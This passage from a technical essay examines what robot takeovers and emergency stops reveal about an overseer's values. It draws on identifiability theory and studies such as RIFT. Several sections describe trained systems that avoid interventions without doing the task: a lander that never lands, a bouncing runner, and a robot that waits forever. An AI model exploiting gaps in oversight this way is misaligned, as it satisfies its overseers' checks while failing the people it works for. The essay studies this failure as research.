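The result is strong evidence against a fixed standard for this kind of feedback, but it does not fit a simple comparison with past behaviour either. Under that comparison, participants who had already seen the detour twice should have felt neutral about seeing it again, but they were at least as harsh as those who had seen the good dog. Perhaps they expected their feedback to have improved the dog. Trainers may also praise improvement as a teaching technique, a motive that hardly applies to someone grabbing the controls to prevent a collision. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) offers evidence closer to takeovers, because it predicts when people will physically correct a moving robot. The predictions improved when the model ignored the robot's distance from the goal. The paper concludes that people attend more to cues such as how efficiently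 the robot moves, which signal whether it is behaving as expected.

### Judging well and acting badly

The simulated overseers of Luo and colleagues can judge actions well and still act badly, because the judging function that scores actions is separate from the acting policy that determines what the overseer does with the controls. With a tolerance δ, the overseer is likely to take over when

Q_judge(s, own action) > Q_judge(s, robot's action) + δ.

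The bar depends on both the judging function and the acting policy, so learning the bar from a log isn't enough to determine how good each one is.

Luo and colleagues used walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, to test how much the skill of the overseer's own walking and the quality of the data behind the judging function matter. They varied both, trained a robot to avoid the resulting takeovers, and scored how well it walked, with 100 matching a reference expert.

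| Skill of the overseer's own actions | Poor judging function (10%) | Middling (60%) | Good (110%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 110% | 78.90 | 85.91 | 108.99 |
| About 20% | 33.55 | 66.80 | 102.85 |

With a good judging function, replacing a skilled overseer with a very unskilled one lowered the robot's score by only about 6 points. With the unskilled overseer, replacing the good judging function with a poor one lowered it by 69. The top-left score is unreliable, with a spread of 50 points across runs, but the pattern in the bottom row is clear. HG-DAgger, which copies what the overseer does, scored only 11.94 with an equally unskilled overseer. Poor driving during takeovers is therefore no reason to distrust the overseer's decisions about when to step in.

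It is less clear how the robot became so much better than the overseer. A robot that copied the unskilled overseer's every step would have a shortfall of zero and would trigger takeovers only by chance, so the rule allows bad walking. Learning began with ten recordings of expert walking, scored as though nobody had objected to them, which may partly explain the improvement. But the recordings can't explain all of it, because the robot scored only about 19 when the unskilled overseer stepped in at random moments.

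The reference action changes even within this one paper. In the simulations, it is the overseer's own action, scored by the judging function. In the mathematical analysis, the overseer steps in when the robot's action falls short of what an agent acting on the judging function would do, or when it falls short of the overseer's own action as scored by the overseer's value function.

### The action the overseer takes instead

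At every takeover, the log records one candidate for the reference action, which is what the overseer did next. If that were always the action they had in mind when they stepped in, then under the threshold rule without noise, it would have to beat the robot's action by more than the tolerance every time.

In Teegavarapu and colleagues' recordings of human overseers, the overseer's action had a higher value than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant. On average, the overseer's actions left the robot more than three times as many steps from the goal as the best action would have, compared with about twice as many for demonstrations by people. In 30% of the stretches under human control, the robot ended up farther from success than it began.

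The values in this comparison came from reference systems the researchers had trained, and an overseer may have disagreed with those values. Each task had more than one solution, so if an overseer preferred to grasp an object from the right and the reference system had learned to grasp it from the left, a sensible correction could look like a mistake. The participants also steered with a 3D mouse, which may have made their movements clumsier than they intended. A takeover lasts for many steps, most of which come too late to have influenced the decision to step in.

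The study therefore doesn't rule out that people compare the robot with what they imagine doing themselves, and they may well do so. But its results make the recorded action a poor substitute for the reference action. Spencer and colleagues, for example, require the overseer's action to be better than the alternatives in the same situation. Between 30% and 48% of these corrections would violate that constraint by the reference systems' values.

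If overseers react to stalled progress, as these recordings suggest, they may not compare individual actions at all. Under the progress rule of Teegavarapu and colleagues, the overseer is likely to step in when

V(now) − V(k steps ago) < cutoff,

where V is the value of the robot's situation. Here the robot's own recent past serves as the reference. The old ambiguity returns, because an overseer who expects a gain of 0.2 and forgives a deficit of 0.2 has the same cutoff as one who expects no gain and forgives nothing.

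When they tested this rule on recordings not used to tune it, it caught 61% of the takeover moments, and 17.5% of the moments it flagged were real takeovers. A rule based on the value of a single action caught 45%, and about 11% of the moments it flagged were real takeovers. Flagging moments at random, at the true takeover rate, would score about 8% on both measures. Progress is the better predictor, but single actions evidently matter a little, and neither rule explains most of what the overseers did. Participants in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* gave reasons that fit the progress rule, such as the robot stopping or getting stuck near a wall, and one deliberately gave it time to recover. But they also mentioned narrow passages and dead ends, which suggests that some reacted to the surroundings as well as to the robot's progress.

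*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) proposes another rule, in which errors add up until their total reaches a threshold. If the errors are shortfalls, this rule could separate the reference action from the tolerance. Suppose one overseer compares with the 100 cm pass and takes over when the total exceeds 5.5, and another compares with the 80 cm pass and takes over when it exceeds 2.5. If the robot passes each person at 60 cm, the totals are 2, 4 and 6 for the first overseer and 1, 2 and 3 for the second, so both take over at the third pass. If it passes each person at 40 cm, every pass adds 5 to the first overseer's total and 4 to the second's. The overseer who compares with 80 cm then takes over at the first pass, and the one who compares with 100 cm takes over at the second. They differ because the reference action's value is counted at every pass but the threshold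 only once.

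## Why actions far from the boundary reveal little

With enough takeovers, we can locate the boundary as precisely as we like, but only if the robot acts close enough to it. Suppose again that the corridor overseer makes no random errors. Suppose also, although takeovers alone can't show this, that they never prefer a closer pass to a wider one. Their takeovers then depend on one unknown number, the distance below which they take over.

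### Searching for the boundary

The five original passes put the overseer's minimum acceptable distance between 40 and 60 cm, and only a pass inside that range can narrow it. A takeover at 20 cm adds no information, because anyone who rejects a 40 cm pass also rejects a closer one.

If the robot passes people at random distances between 0 and 100 cm, one pass in five falls within that 20 cm range. When the range has shrunk to 1 cm, only one pass in a hundred does. On average, it takes about 200 passes to narrow the range to 1 cm and about 2,000 to narrow it to 1 mm. Only about ten of the first 200 passes narrow the range.

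An engineer who can choose the distance does much better by bisection, which means always trying the midpoint of the remaining range. Seven passes narrow the full 100 cm to less than 1 cm, and ten narrow it to less than 1 mm. More generally, to find a threshold on a line well enough to misclassify at most a fraction ε of cases, a learner needs about 1/ε randomly chosen examples, but only about log(1/ε) if it can choose them by bisection (Gonen, Sabato and Shalev-Shwartz, 2011, *Active Learning of Halfspaces under a Margin Assumption*).

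That saving can disappear when actions differ in more than one respect. Gonen and colleagues describe examples spaced evenly around a circle, where a single straight line can separate any one of them from the rest. Suppose the robot can make 100 kinds of pass arranged this way, and the overseer objects to one kind or to none. An accepted pass reveals nothing about the other kinds, so in the worst case the robot has to try all 100, whatever order it chooses. Bisection works in the corridor because the passes lie along a line, so the robot can infer from each decision how the overseer would judge all the passes on one side.

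### How much one noisy decision reveals

Bisection also relies on the overseer never making a mistake. If they accidentally allow a pass at 45 cm, the search discards everything above 45 cm, including the true boundary, and never returns to it. When the overseer sometimes makes mistakes, finding the boundary takes repeated observations, and the number needed depends on where the robot acts.

Under the noisy threshold rule, the probability of a takeover is Φ(z), where z = (D − τ)/σ is how far the shortfall D exceeds the tolerance τ, in units of the noise scale σ. If two overseers with slightly different tolerances would both almost certainly take over from a given pass, watching them do so hardly helps us tell which is which. If one would take over 50% of the time and the other 45%, each decision carries some information, and we can eventually tell them apart by repeating the pass.

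Fisher information, named after the statistician Ronald Fisher, makes this precise. It compares how much the probability of a takeover depends on the tolerance with how much the outcome varies by chance. Raising the tolerance slightly lowers the takeover probability at a rate of φ(z)/σ, where φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z. A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p). Squaring the rate and dividing by the variance gives the information in one observation:

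I(τ) = φ(z)² / (σ²Φ(z)(1 − Φ(z))).

Information from independent observations adds up. With many observations, the standard error of a good estimate (its typical distance from the truth) is about 1 divided by the square root of the total information.

The table gives this information in units of 1/σ². The figures are the same for negative z, except that the takeover probability becomes the probability of no takeover. The last column is about the noise scale.

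| z | Takeover probability | Information about the tolerance | Observations worth one at the boundary | Information about the noise scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.637 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 84% | 0.439 | 1.5 | 0.439 |
| 2 | 97.7% | 0.131 | 4.9 | 0.524 |
| 3 | 99.87% | 0.0146 | 44 | 0.131 |
| 4 | 99.997% | 0.00057 | about 1,100 | 0.009 |

The corridor overseer has a tolerance of 3 and a noise scale of 2. If we know the shortfalls and the noise scale, estimating the tolerance with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 25 passes exactly at the boundary, 28 at 60 cm, 37 at 40 cm and 60 at 100 cm. At 20 cm, where z is 3, it takes about 1,100. The overseer would fail to take over in only one or two of those passes, so the estimate would depend almost entirely on those exceptions, and even the standard error would be unreliable.

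If we know the values but not the reference action, the same formula gives the information about the bar, h(s). Because D − τ equals h(s) − Q(s,a), raising the bar has the same effect as lowering the tolerance, τ, by the same amount.

A steadier overseer reveals more at the boundary and less away from it. For an action whose shortfall exceeds the tolerance by 1, a noise scale of 1 gives z = 1 and information of 0.439, while a noise scale of 0.25 gives z = 4 and information of 0.00057 × 16, or about 0.009. At the boundary, reducing the noise scale this way raises the information from 0.637 to about 10. As the noise scale approaches zero, the informative region narrows to the boundary, as in the noiseless case.

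Estimating the noise scale σ requires different observations. If we know the tolerance τ, the information about σ is z² times the information about τ. The information about σ is zero at the boundary, where the probability of a takeover is one half however noisy the overseer is. It peaks at about 0.61/σ² near z = 1.6 and then declines, because far from the boundary even a fairly noisy overseer hardly ever deviates from the rule.

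When the tolerance τ and the noise scale σ are both unknown, passes at a single distance cannot determine either. A takeover rate of 84% at 40 cm implies only that (5 − τ)/σ is about 1. A second rate, 31% at 60 cm, implies that (2 − τ)/σ is about −0.5, and solving the two equations gives a tolerance of 3 and a noise scale of 2. Passes one noise scale on either side of the boundary are a good compromise for estimating both, since each carries 69% of the maximum information about the tolerance and 72% of the maximum about the noise scale.

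### Data that stay away from the boundary

In these calculations, we assumed that passes differ in only one way and that the noise follows a bell curve. Without those assumptions, we may be unable to answer a question using only cases far from the boundary, no matter how much data we collect.

Suppose the robot's speed varies between 0.5 and 1 metre per second. One overseer requires a gap of 20 cm plus 40 cm for every metre per second, which comes to 40 cm at the lowest speed and 60 cm at the highest. Another requires 50 cm at any speed. If every pass in the log is either wider than 80 cm or closer than 20 cm, both overseers take over on all the close passes and none of the wide ones. They disagree only about passes between 40 and 60 cm, which the robot never made. The log is consistent with any effect of speed on the required gap between −120 and 120 cm per metre per second, so we can't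 tell from it whether the overseer wants a faster robot to leave more room or less.

Charles Manski's *Semiparametric analysis of discrete response* (1985) established the general result. In his model, a person decides according to a weighted sum of features, such as distance and speed, plus a random error. He assumes only that the error is as likely to be positive as negative, so its size and shape are unknown and may change from case to case. If the features stay within fixed limits and the weighted sum always stays at least a fixed amount away from zero, the data do not identify even the relative weights. In the corridor, the relative weights determine how many centimetres of extra room make up for a given increase in speed.

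A small enough change in the weights moves every weighted sum by less than its distance from zero, so no sum changes sign. With errors this unrestricted, the decisions reveal only the sign of each sum. An overseer takes over more than half the time when the sum is positive and less than half the time when it is negative, but the exact frequency, whether 70% or 99%, could come from the weights or from the unknown error. *Operational Characteristics of Maximum Score Estimation* (Manski and Thompson, 1985) states that two sets of weights can be told apart only if the data include cases where their sums have opposite signs.

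Manski also proved that the data identify the weights up to scale if one feature that matters can take any value, whatever the values of the others. Without such a feature, the data may only bound the weights, as in the speed example. Komarova's *Binary choice models with discrete regressors* (2013) derives the tightest possible bounds when every feature takes only discrete values, as distance would if the robot always passed at one of five preset distances.

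Data within fixed limits can still be enough. *New possibilities in identification of binary choice models with fixed effects* (Zhu, 2022) studies people who each make two decisions and have an unknown personal constant, which for overseers could be individual strictness. It shows that identification depends on whether the data include cases on both sides of the dividing line and fill the space around it. A log can fail either condition. If the robot never passes closer than 60 cm and the overseer never takes over, any boundary below 60 cm fits. In the speed example, the log has plenty of cases on both sides, but lines with different tilts fit in the empty band between them.

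If the noise follows a bell curve of constant width, takeover frequencies carry information at any distance from the boundary. Under that assumption, the overseer fails to take over once in 740 passes at z = 3 and once in about 32,000 at z = 4. An estimate based on such passes depends on the assumed curve being accurate for very rare events, where we have least reason to trust it.

Dropping that assumption makes the weights harder to estimate, even when the robot acts near the boundary. The maximum score estimator, which Manski introduced in 1975, chooses the weights that correctly predict the most decisions. Seijo and Sen explain in *Bootstrapping Manski's Maximum Score Estimator* that its error shrinks with the cube root of the number of observations, whereas most estimators' error shrinks with the square root. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as much data instead of four.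 The estimator's accuracy also depends on how the random errors behave at the boundary. The usual way to measure uncertainty, recalculating the estimate on random resamples of the data, does not work for this estimator.

### Training makes takeovers rare

A robot that learns from takeovers tends to stop causing them. When Luo and colleagues trained a simulated robot hand to rotate a pen, the simulated overseer stepped in less often as the hand's success rate rose. They take the decline as a sign that the takeovers carried useful information about the task, and the robot's improvement supports this interpretation. But the decline also usually means that each additional hour of supervision reveals less about the overseer.

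How much the overseer's takeovers reveal depends on where the robot settles. Under the rule that Luo and colleagues simulate, the overseer has the same 5% chance of taking over anywhere on the accepted side of the boundary, so once the robot is on that side, it has no reason to move farther in. It could settle right beside the boundary, where small variations in its behaviour would keep testing the overseer's judgment.

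Under the noisy threshold rule, the robot benefits from moving farther away. Suppose the corridor overseer is fairly steady, with a noise scale of 0.5. Widening the gap from 60 to 80 cm cuts the takeover rate from 2.3% to 0.003%, and it cuts the information each pass gives about the tolerance by a factor of about 230. Training therefore pushes the robot away from the passes that would best reveal the overseer's tolerance.

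Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma (2025), in *Active Learning of General Halfspaces*, calculate how much harder learning can become when one of two labels is rare. A halfspace is everything on one side of a flat boundary, such as all the passes whose weighted sum of features exceeds some limit. Each example has d features that vary independently along bell curves, and the rarer label applies to a share p of examples. The learner can choose which examples to have labelled from a pool of m unlabelled ones.

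They prove that no learning method can do well on every halfspace with fewer than roughly d/(p log m) labels. With fewer labels, every method has some halfspace on which it misclassifies more than p/2 of cases with probability at least 2/3. This is a poor result because always predicting the common label misclassifies only p. Ignoring the logarithm and constant factors, a problem with 10 features needs about 100 labels when takeovers make up 10% of cases, and 10,000 when they make up 0.1%.

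If a fraction p of examples are rare, the learner needs about 1/p labels to find the first one. With many features, two randomly drawn examples usually have little in common, so finding one rare example barely helps in finding the next. The learner needs about d rare examples, where d is the number of features, before their average points clearly towards the rare side. An overseer labels every moment they watch, so the bound means roughly that they must watch for long enough to take over about d times. The bound assumes the worst-case halfspace and features that follow a bell curve, so a real robot may need less supervision.

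A learner that can construct its own examples needs far fewer labels. If a fraction p of cases have the rare label and there are d features, a method from Diakonikolas and colleagues needs roughly 1/p labels to find the rare side and then a number proportional to d to locate the boundary, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 10 features and takeovers in 0.1% of cases, the largest term in the label count falls from about 10,000 to about 1,000. A learner that already has a few random examples of the rare label can skip most of the 1/p search. An engineer who wants to study a well-trained robot's overseer therefore has good reason to keep the takeovers from early in training, as long as the overseer's standards have not changed since.

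### Uses for distant actions

Distant passes are still useful when we know almost nothing about the tolerance, because they rule out large errors well. Fisher information measures something narrower, which is how well an observation distinguishes a tolerance from others very close to it. With a noise scale of 2, an overseer with a tolerance of 3 takes over from 99.87% of passes at 20 cm, while one with a tolerance of 15 takes over from only 0.13%. A single takeover at 20 cm therefore favours the lower tolerance by about 740 to 1, even though estimating the tolerance with a standard error of 0.5 would take about 1,100 passes at that distance. Bisection likewise needs one accepted pass and one rejected pass, however far apart, before it can start narrowing a range.

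Distant passes can also reveal inattention. Suppose the overseer looks away 5% of the time and never takes over then. At the boundary, this lowers the takeover rate from 50% to 47.5%. An attentive overseer whose tolerance was about 0.13 higher would take over at the same rate, so we could not distinguish the two from passes at the boundary. But in 100 passes at 20 cm, the attentive overseer would fail to take over about 0.1 times on average, and the inattentive one about five times.

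The same inattention makes passes at 20 cm even less useful for estimating the tolerance. An overseer who doesn't take over at that distance was probably looking elsewhere, so the failure is weak evidence of how much they tolerate. With a known 5% rate of inattention, one pass at the boundary is as informative as about 1,600 passes at 20 cm, compared with 44 for an attentive overseer. Diakonikolas and colleagues make a similar point about learners that can construct their own examples. Without noise, such a learner could quickly find the rare side of a boundary by trying extreme examples, but a tiny amount of noise in the labels makes that strategy unreliable.

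On the accepted side of the boundary, a steady overseer with a noise scale of 0.5 should practically never take over from a 100 cm pass. An overseer who repeatedly does may be touching the controls by accident, or may have noticed a hazard that the log doesn't record. They may also be reacting to something other than the value of a single action, such as the stalled progress that preceded many takeovers in Teegavarapu and colleagues' recordings. An engineer who tested only passes near the presumed boundary could mistake any of these for ordinary noise.

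## When the ambiguity changes what a trained system does

An engineer might object that none of this matters in practice. A robot only has to stay on the accepted side of the boundary, which takeovers can locate well. It doesn't need an estimate of how much the overseer values each pass. A theorem supports this objection, and its assumptions show when the objection holds.

### A limit on what the robot can lose

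Luo and colleagues consider a robot that learns only to avoid takeovers, and ask how much of the task's true reward it can lose. They hold it to two standards. One is the overseer's own way of acting, and the other is a reference agent that acts on the overseer's judging function. If V is the total reward that each can expect, and V\* is the total for the best possible behaviour, then

V\* − V(robot) ≤ min{V\* − V(reference agent), V\* − V(overseer)} + δε/(1 − γ).

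The first term on the right is how far the better of the two standards falls short of the best behaviour. The second term limits how much more the robot can lose. The tolerance is δ, and γ sets how much each step counts relative to the one before. The robot's action differs from the overseer's for some share of its time and from the reference agent's for some share, and ε is the larger of the two.

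The second term comes from adding up shortfalls. The shortfall is zero when the robot does what the reference agent would do and at most δ otherwise, because a robot that has learned to avoid takeovers stays within the tolerance. The average shortfall per step is therefore at most δε. Later steps count for less, so all the steps together count as 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ) steps.

Suppose γ is 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no behaviour can earn more than 100 in total. With a tolerance of 0.1 and a robot that acts differently 20% of the time, the second term is 0.1 × 0.2 / 0.01 = 2. If the better standard falls 5 short of the best behaviour, the robot falls at most 7 short. But with a tolerance of 1 and a robot that always acts differently, the second term is 100, so the theorem guarantees nothing, because no robot can fall more than 100 short.

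Even a tolerance that looks tiny can be too large. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for completing a task, and it can complete the task now or wait. Waiting one step carries no direct penalty but lowers the value to 0.99, a shortfall of 0.01. An overseer with a tolerance of 0.02 allows this. The robot faces the same choice at every step, so it can wait forever without provoking a takeover, and get 0 instead of 1. The overseer allows each wait because it judges the wait as though the robot will complete the task immediately afterwards. An overseer with a tolerance of 0.005 would take over at the first wait.

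The theorem also requires the overseer to apply the rule in every situation the robot gets into and to judge actions by their true value. They may make random mistakes, as long as they decide correctly more than half the time. They must have no objection to their own actions or to the reference agent's, so that the robot has some acceptable way to behave. The robot must learn to avoid takeovers as well as possible and then keep working in the environment where it trained.

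The six-by-six grid that Luo and colleagues used meets these conditions almost perfectly. Squares on the right route carried a penalty of at most 0.1, while squares off it carried one between 0.1 and 1, so a good path had to follow the route exactly. The robot practised for 20 rounds, with five supervised runs in each, and an exact calculation method removed any error from the learning algorithm. The robot still learned the wrong values, but it chose well along the route because the overseer's standard allowed almost no other moves.

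Luo and colleagues also tried the method with a human operator and a real robot arm. The arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with 1.5 mm to spare, succeeding in all 20 test trials after six rounds of practice, or about 20 minutes. It learned to unfold a cloth in seven rounds, with a 95% success rate. Nobody programmed the operator's decisions, so this is better evidence about people than the simulations are. But each attempt lasted at most five seconds and had one obvious goal, which left little room for behaviour that was acceptable but useless.

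### What avoiding takeovers leaves open

The case against relying on the boundary comes from *Robust Intervention Learning from Emergency Stop Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026), the February version of a paper later retitled *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*. The paper studies the whole set of policies, or ways of behaving, that minimize takeovers.

This set has a simple form if at least one policy avoids takeovers completely. Each situation then has a list of actions after which the robot can still be sure of avoiding takeovers from then on. This list may be shorter than the list of actions the overseer accepts, because an acceptable turn may lead to a dead end where every action provokes a takeover. A policy belongs to the set exactly when it always chooses from these lists, in any proportions. In the original corridor, the robot can pass at 100,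 80 or 60 cm, or mix the three.

Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative the takeovers are by the spread, which is the largest difference in true reward between any two policies in the set. If the spread is small, every policy in the set is nearly as good as the best one there, so it hardly matters which one the robot learns. In the corridor, the spread is 2 for the original overseer (true reward ranges from 0 at 100 cm to −2 at 60 cm), 20 for the scaled overseer, and 2.9 for the stretched one.

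Those three overseers produce the same log, so an engineer can't calculate from the takeovers how informative they were. But an assumption about the overseer can limit the spread. If the overseer follows the threshold rule everywhere and compares each action with the best one, no takeover-free policy loses more than the tolerance per step on average. Luo and colleagues' guarantee is in effect a limit on the spread.

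When the spread is large, some method must choose among the policies, and no method suits every reward. Whatever policy a method chooses, another policy in the set takes some action in some situation more often or less often than the chosen one does. If the reward is 1 for that action in that situation when the other policy takes it more often, or −1 when the other policy takes it less often, and 0 for everything else, then the other policy is better.

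The proof is weaker than it first appears because it doesn't require this reward to fit the overseer's takeovers. But in the corridor, rewards that do fit can conflict in the same way. The original overseer and one who likes 60 cm best both take over at 40 and 20 cm, yet a robot that always leaves 100 cm is right only for the original overseer.

### Staying close to earlier behaviour

Pronovost and colleagues fill the gap with the robot's prior policy, which is how it behaved before it learned from takeovers and which it might have learned by imitating demonstrations. Their method, RIFT, penalises takeovers and adds a smaller penalty, with weight ω, for departing from the prior policy. When ω is very small, the robot gives priority to avoiding takeovers and stays as close to the prior policy as that allows.

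In the corridor, this means dropping the 40 and 20 cm passes and keeping the others in their old proportions. Here are two invented prior policies, with shortfalls for the original overseer:

| Passing distance | Prior A | A after training | Prior B | B after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cm | 40% | 44% | 10% | 11% |
| 80 cm | 30% | 33% | 20% | 22% |
| 60 cm | 20% | 22% | 60% | 67% |
| 40 cm | 8% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
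| 20 cm | 2% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| *Average shortfall* | *1.28* | *0.78* | *1.98* | *1.56* |

Both robots improve and neither provokes another takeover, but A has half of B's shortfall. If the overseer liked 60 cm best, B would be the better robot. Pronovost and colleagues prove that, as ω approaches zero, the robot acts as though each allowed action earned a reward equal to the logarithm of its probability under the prior policy, with a bonus for varied behaviour. Where the takeovers don't reveal the overseer's values, the robot's old habits therefore guide its choices instead.

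### The lander that never landed

Pronovost and colleagues compared RIFT with simply avoiding takeovers, as the method of Luo and colleagues does. Their main test was Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a small spacecraft must touch down on a landing area. A score of 200 or more counts as success. The simulated overseer used an emergency stop with a tolerance of 5, 3 or 1. Its values came from a system trained on the true reward. The prior policies were trained to imitate that system and varied in skill.

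Avoiding stops was enough only when the overseer was strict. The theorem suggests this is because looser tolerances permit larger losses. With γ at 0.99, as in these experiments, tolerances of 5, 3 and 1 permit losses of up to 500, 300 and 100. These losses are only roughly comparable to a score of 200, because the score doesn't discount later rewards, but tolerances of 5 and 3 clearly allow a robot to fail the whole task.

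Further runs made the overseer less reliable. These are the success rates:

| Overseer | Avoiding stops only | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| No delay or mistakes | 62% | 99% |
| Stops 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Misses 80% of the moments that call for a stop | 31% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of them | 20% | 95% |
| Wrongly stops 80% of good runs | 47% | 92% |
| Wrongly stops 99% of good runs | 59% | 61% |

The figures for avoiding stops only are uncertain, most of them by 15 to 25 percentage points either way, so their ups and downs mean little. The gap between the methods is clear in every row but the last. Wrong stops do more damage than missed ones because they end the run and hide everything that would have come later, whereas missed stops only make the average penalty smaller.

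In another experiment, the overseer ignored values and stopped the craft only when it was descending too fast for its height above the ground. Both methods learned to avoid being stopped, but the robot trained only for that stayed away from the ground and never landed, while RIFT learned to land. Pronovost and colleagues got similar results with other rules of this kind. RIFT sometimes crashed when the overseer reacted only to the craft's horizontal position or motion, since a crash alone would not make such an overseer step in.

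This overseer breaks the theorem's first condition because they don't apply the threshold rule when the craft stays in the air forever, even though that greatly reduces the true reward. From the log alone, we can't tell this overseer from one who wants the craft to hover.

In one variant, the overseer also objected to descents that the expert system itself made. RIFT then approached the landing area more slowly than any behaviour it had learned from, and circled back for a second attempt if the first failed. So the robot can learn to do better than the prior policy.

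The same pattern appeared in two simulations of movement on land. In Half Cheetah, where a two-legged body has to run forward, the robot trained only to avoid takeovers bounced up and down and made slow progress, while the one trained with RIFT ran faster. In Bipedal Walker, RIFT did better at several tolerances.

RIFT helps only if the prior policy contains information that the takeovers lack. Pronovost and colleagues tested this by training a prior policy on the takeovers alone. That policy already landed successfully almost half the time, and RIFT hardly changed that. A prior policy that chooses every action with equal probability doesn't help either, because it makes the two methods identical.

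Every overseer in these experiments was a program. Pronovost and colleagues explain that it is hard to control precisely when human subjects step in. The experiments therefore show what happens when an overseer is lenient or watches for only one kind of danger, but not how often people behave that way. The recordings by Teegavarapu and colleagues give some reason for optimism, because the people in them tended to step in when progress stalled. Someone who does that would not let a lander hover for long, but might still accept the bouncing runner, because it moves forward.

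### Questions with one answer and questions with several

Skalse and colleagues offer a principle that explains both the successes and the failures. Ambiguity is harmless for a particular use if every reward that fits the data gives the same answer. In symbols, let f(R) be the data that a reward R would produce, and g(R) the answer we would get if we knew R. The data are sufficient if

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

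The same test works for value functions, which assign a value to each action in each situation. Whether takeovers are informative enough depends on what the information will be used for.

#### The same task

Every value function that fits the log makes the same prediction about whether the corridor overseer will take over if the robot passes at 60 cm again. The functions differ on which pass is best, unless the overseer accepts only one action in each situation. The grid world was close to that case.

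Skalse and colleagues find that many other kinds of data are enough to find the best policy in a fixed environment, including demonstrations from the kinds of expert researchers usually assume. Comparisons made without random error are an exception, because they may not determine how large the gaps between outcomes are, which matters when actions have uncertain results. Takeovers under the noiseless threshold rule provide even less information, so the finding about demonstrations does not extend to them.

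#### Changed dynamics

In the earlier corridor example, pedestrians startle half the time when the robot passes at 60 cm. A reward of −4 for each startle and a reward of −2 for every such pass both make the pass worth −2 on average. In a hospital ward where 90% of people startle, the first reward makes the same pass worth −3.6, while the second still makes it worth −2. If overseers take over when a pass is worth less than −3, the overseer with the first reward takes over in the ward and the other does not, although they agreed about every pass in the corridor.

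Skalse and colleagues prove a much more general result that covers any data source that reveals no more than the values do. Wherever the new environment responds differently to an action, the learned reward for that action could average out to any number, whatever the true reward is. The environments may differ only slightly, as a simulator does from the real building.

This result depends on letting the reward vary with what happens next. Making the reward depend only on the situation and the action removes that freedom, but the dreaded corridor shows that another remains. The second overseer there valued every pass 10 lower but attached a reward of 9 to going in, so entering was worth 0 to both overseers. Suppose the door now jams half the time and leaves the robot outside, with nothing more to gain or lose. Trying the door is still worth 0 to the first overseer. To the second it is worth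 9 + 0.9 × 0.5 × (−10) = 4.5, because the attempt still earns the full 9, while the loss of 10 follows only half the time. If going round the building is worth 4 to both and their tolerance is 3, only the first overseer takes over when the robot tries the door. Before the door began to jam, both would have taken over.

#### A new trade-off between harms

Suppose the robot can also wait for people to go by, which delays a delivery. Two overseers both compare with an immediate 100 cm pass, worth 0, and have a tolerance of 3:

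| Action | Value to the first overseer | Value to the second | Takeover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass at 60 cm, no delay | −2 | −1 | no |
| Pass at 100 cm after 10 seconds | −1 | −2 | no |
| Pass at 40 cm, no delay | −5 | −9 | yes |
| Pass at 100 cm after 20 seconds | −9 | −5 | yes |

The first overseer cares more about delay when the harms are large, and the second cares more about distance. This difference doesn't matter much as long as the robot can pass immediately at 100 cm. But a crowded corridor may force it to choose between waiting and passing closer.

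A wrong guess between the first two rows loses 1 in value, and could never lose more than the tolerance of 3, because both actions lie between the bar and the reference action. A wrong guess between the last two rows loses 4, and could lose 4,000 under other values that fit the same takeovers. The boundary protects the robot from bad mistakes as long as it has an acceptable option. When every option is unacceptable, which may be when the choice matters most, takeovers don't show which is least bad.

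### Choosing for the worst remaining case

If the data leave several candidates, the robot could do whatever turns out acceptably under all of them. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* develops this idea for rewards. For each option x, find the largest loss L(r,x) over all the rewards r that fit the data. Then choose the option for which this largest loss is smallest:

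minimise over x: max L(r,x).

The loss depends on the use. For behaviour in a new environment, it is the gap between the highest total reward possible there under r and the total x would earn. The worst-case loss of the chosen option measures how much the ambiguity matters. The test from Skalse and colleagues gives only a yes or no, so it doesn't distinguish a trivial disagreement between candidates from a disastrous one.

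The paper illustrates the method with a three-lane road on which a driver can run into balls, squares and triangles. A person called Alice values them at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The learner doesn't know these values and has to estimate how much more she likes a policy that always steers right than one that always steers left, using six pieces of feedback from demonstrations and comparisons. The true answer is 0.39.

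The rewards that fit this feedback put the answer anywhere between −0.62 and 1.02. The safest estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. Choosing an arbitrary reward that fits, as most existing methods do, could give an error of about 1.64. The midpoint is close to the truth here, but the range includes zero, so the feedback doesn't establish which policy Alice prefers. The example also stops at estimating a preference, without choosing how to drive.

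Takeovers pose an extra difficulty, because multiplying the overseer's values and tolerance by any positive number, such as 1,000, leaves the log unchanged but multiplies every loss by that number. The worst-case loss is therefore unlimited for any option that could be wrong. The paper avoids this by requiring rewards to lie between 0 and 1. A natural alternative with takeovers is to measure losses in units of the tolerance.

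Suppose the corridor overseer compares each pass with the best one, and we assume nothing else about their values. Any of the three accepted passes might be the best, and the other two might each be a full tolerance worse. Always choosing the same pass can therefore lose a full tolerance. Choosing at random, with equal probability for each of the three, loses at most 2/3 of a tolerance on average, and no other set of probabilities has a better worst case.

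That is a strange way to drive, and it results from allowing for an overseer who likes 60 cm best. If we assume that the overseer never prefers a closer pass, then 100 cm is the right choice for every remaining candidate and the worst-case loss is zero, so this modest assumption helps more here than the robust method does. The paper considers only the worst case because it assumes nobody can say how probable each candidate is. An engineer who could estimate those probabilities would probably give little weight to the candidate that favours 60 cm, and might do better by minimising the average loss.

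The robust method gives no answer when the robot must choose between passing at 40 cm and waiting 20 seconds. Either option could be worse than the other by any number of tolerances, so the worst case is unlimited whichever the robot chooses. According to the paper, some problems have no robust solution, and the engineer must then collect more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee.

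## Assumptions that recover more, and how they fail

An engineer who can't collect more feedback can assume more about the overseer. With a correct assumption, the engineer can work out how the overseer weighs room against delay, or which of two unacceptable passes they mind less. But the answers look just as precise when the assumption is false, and the takeovers may not show the mistake.

### Conventions and claims

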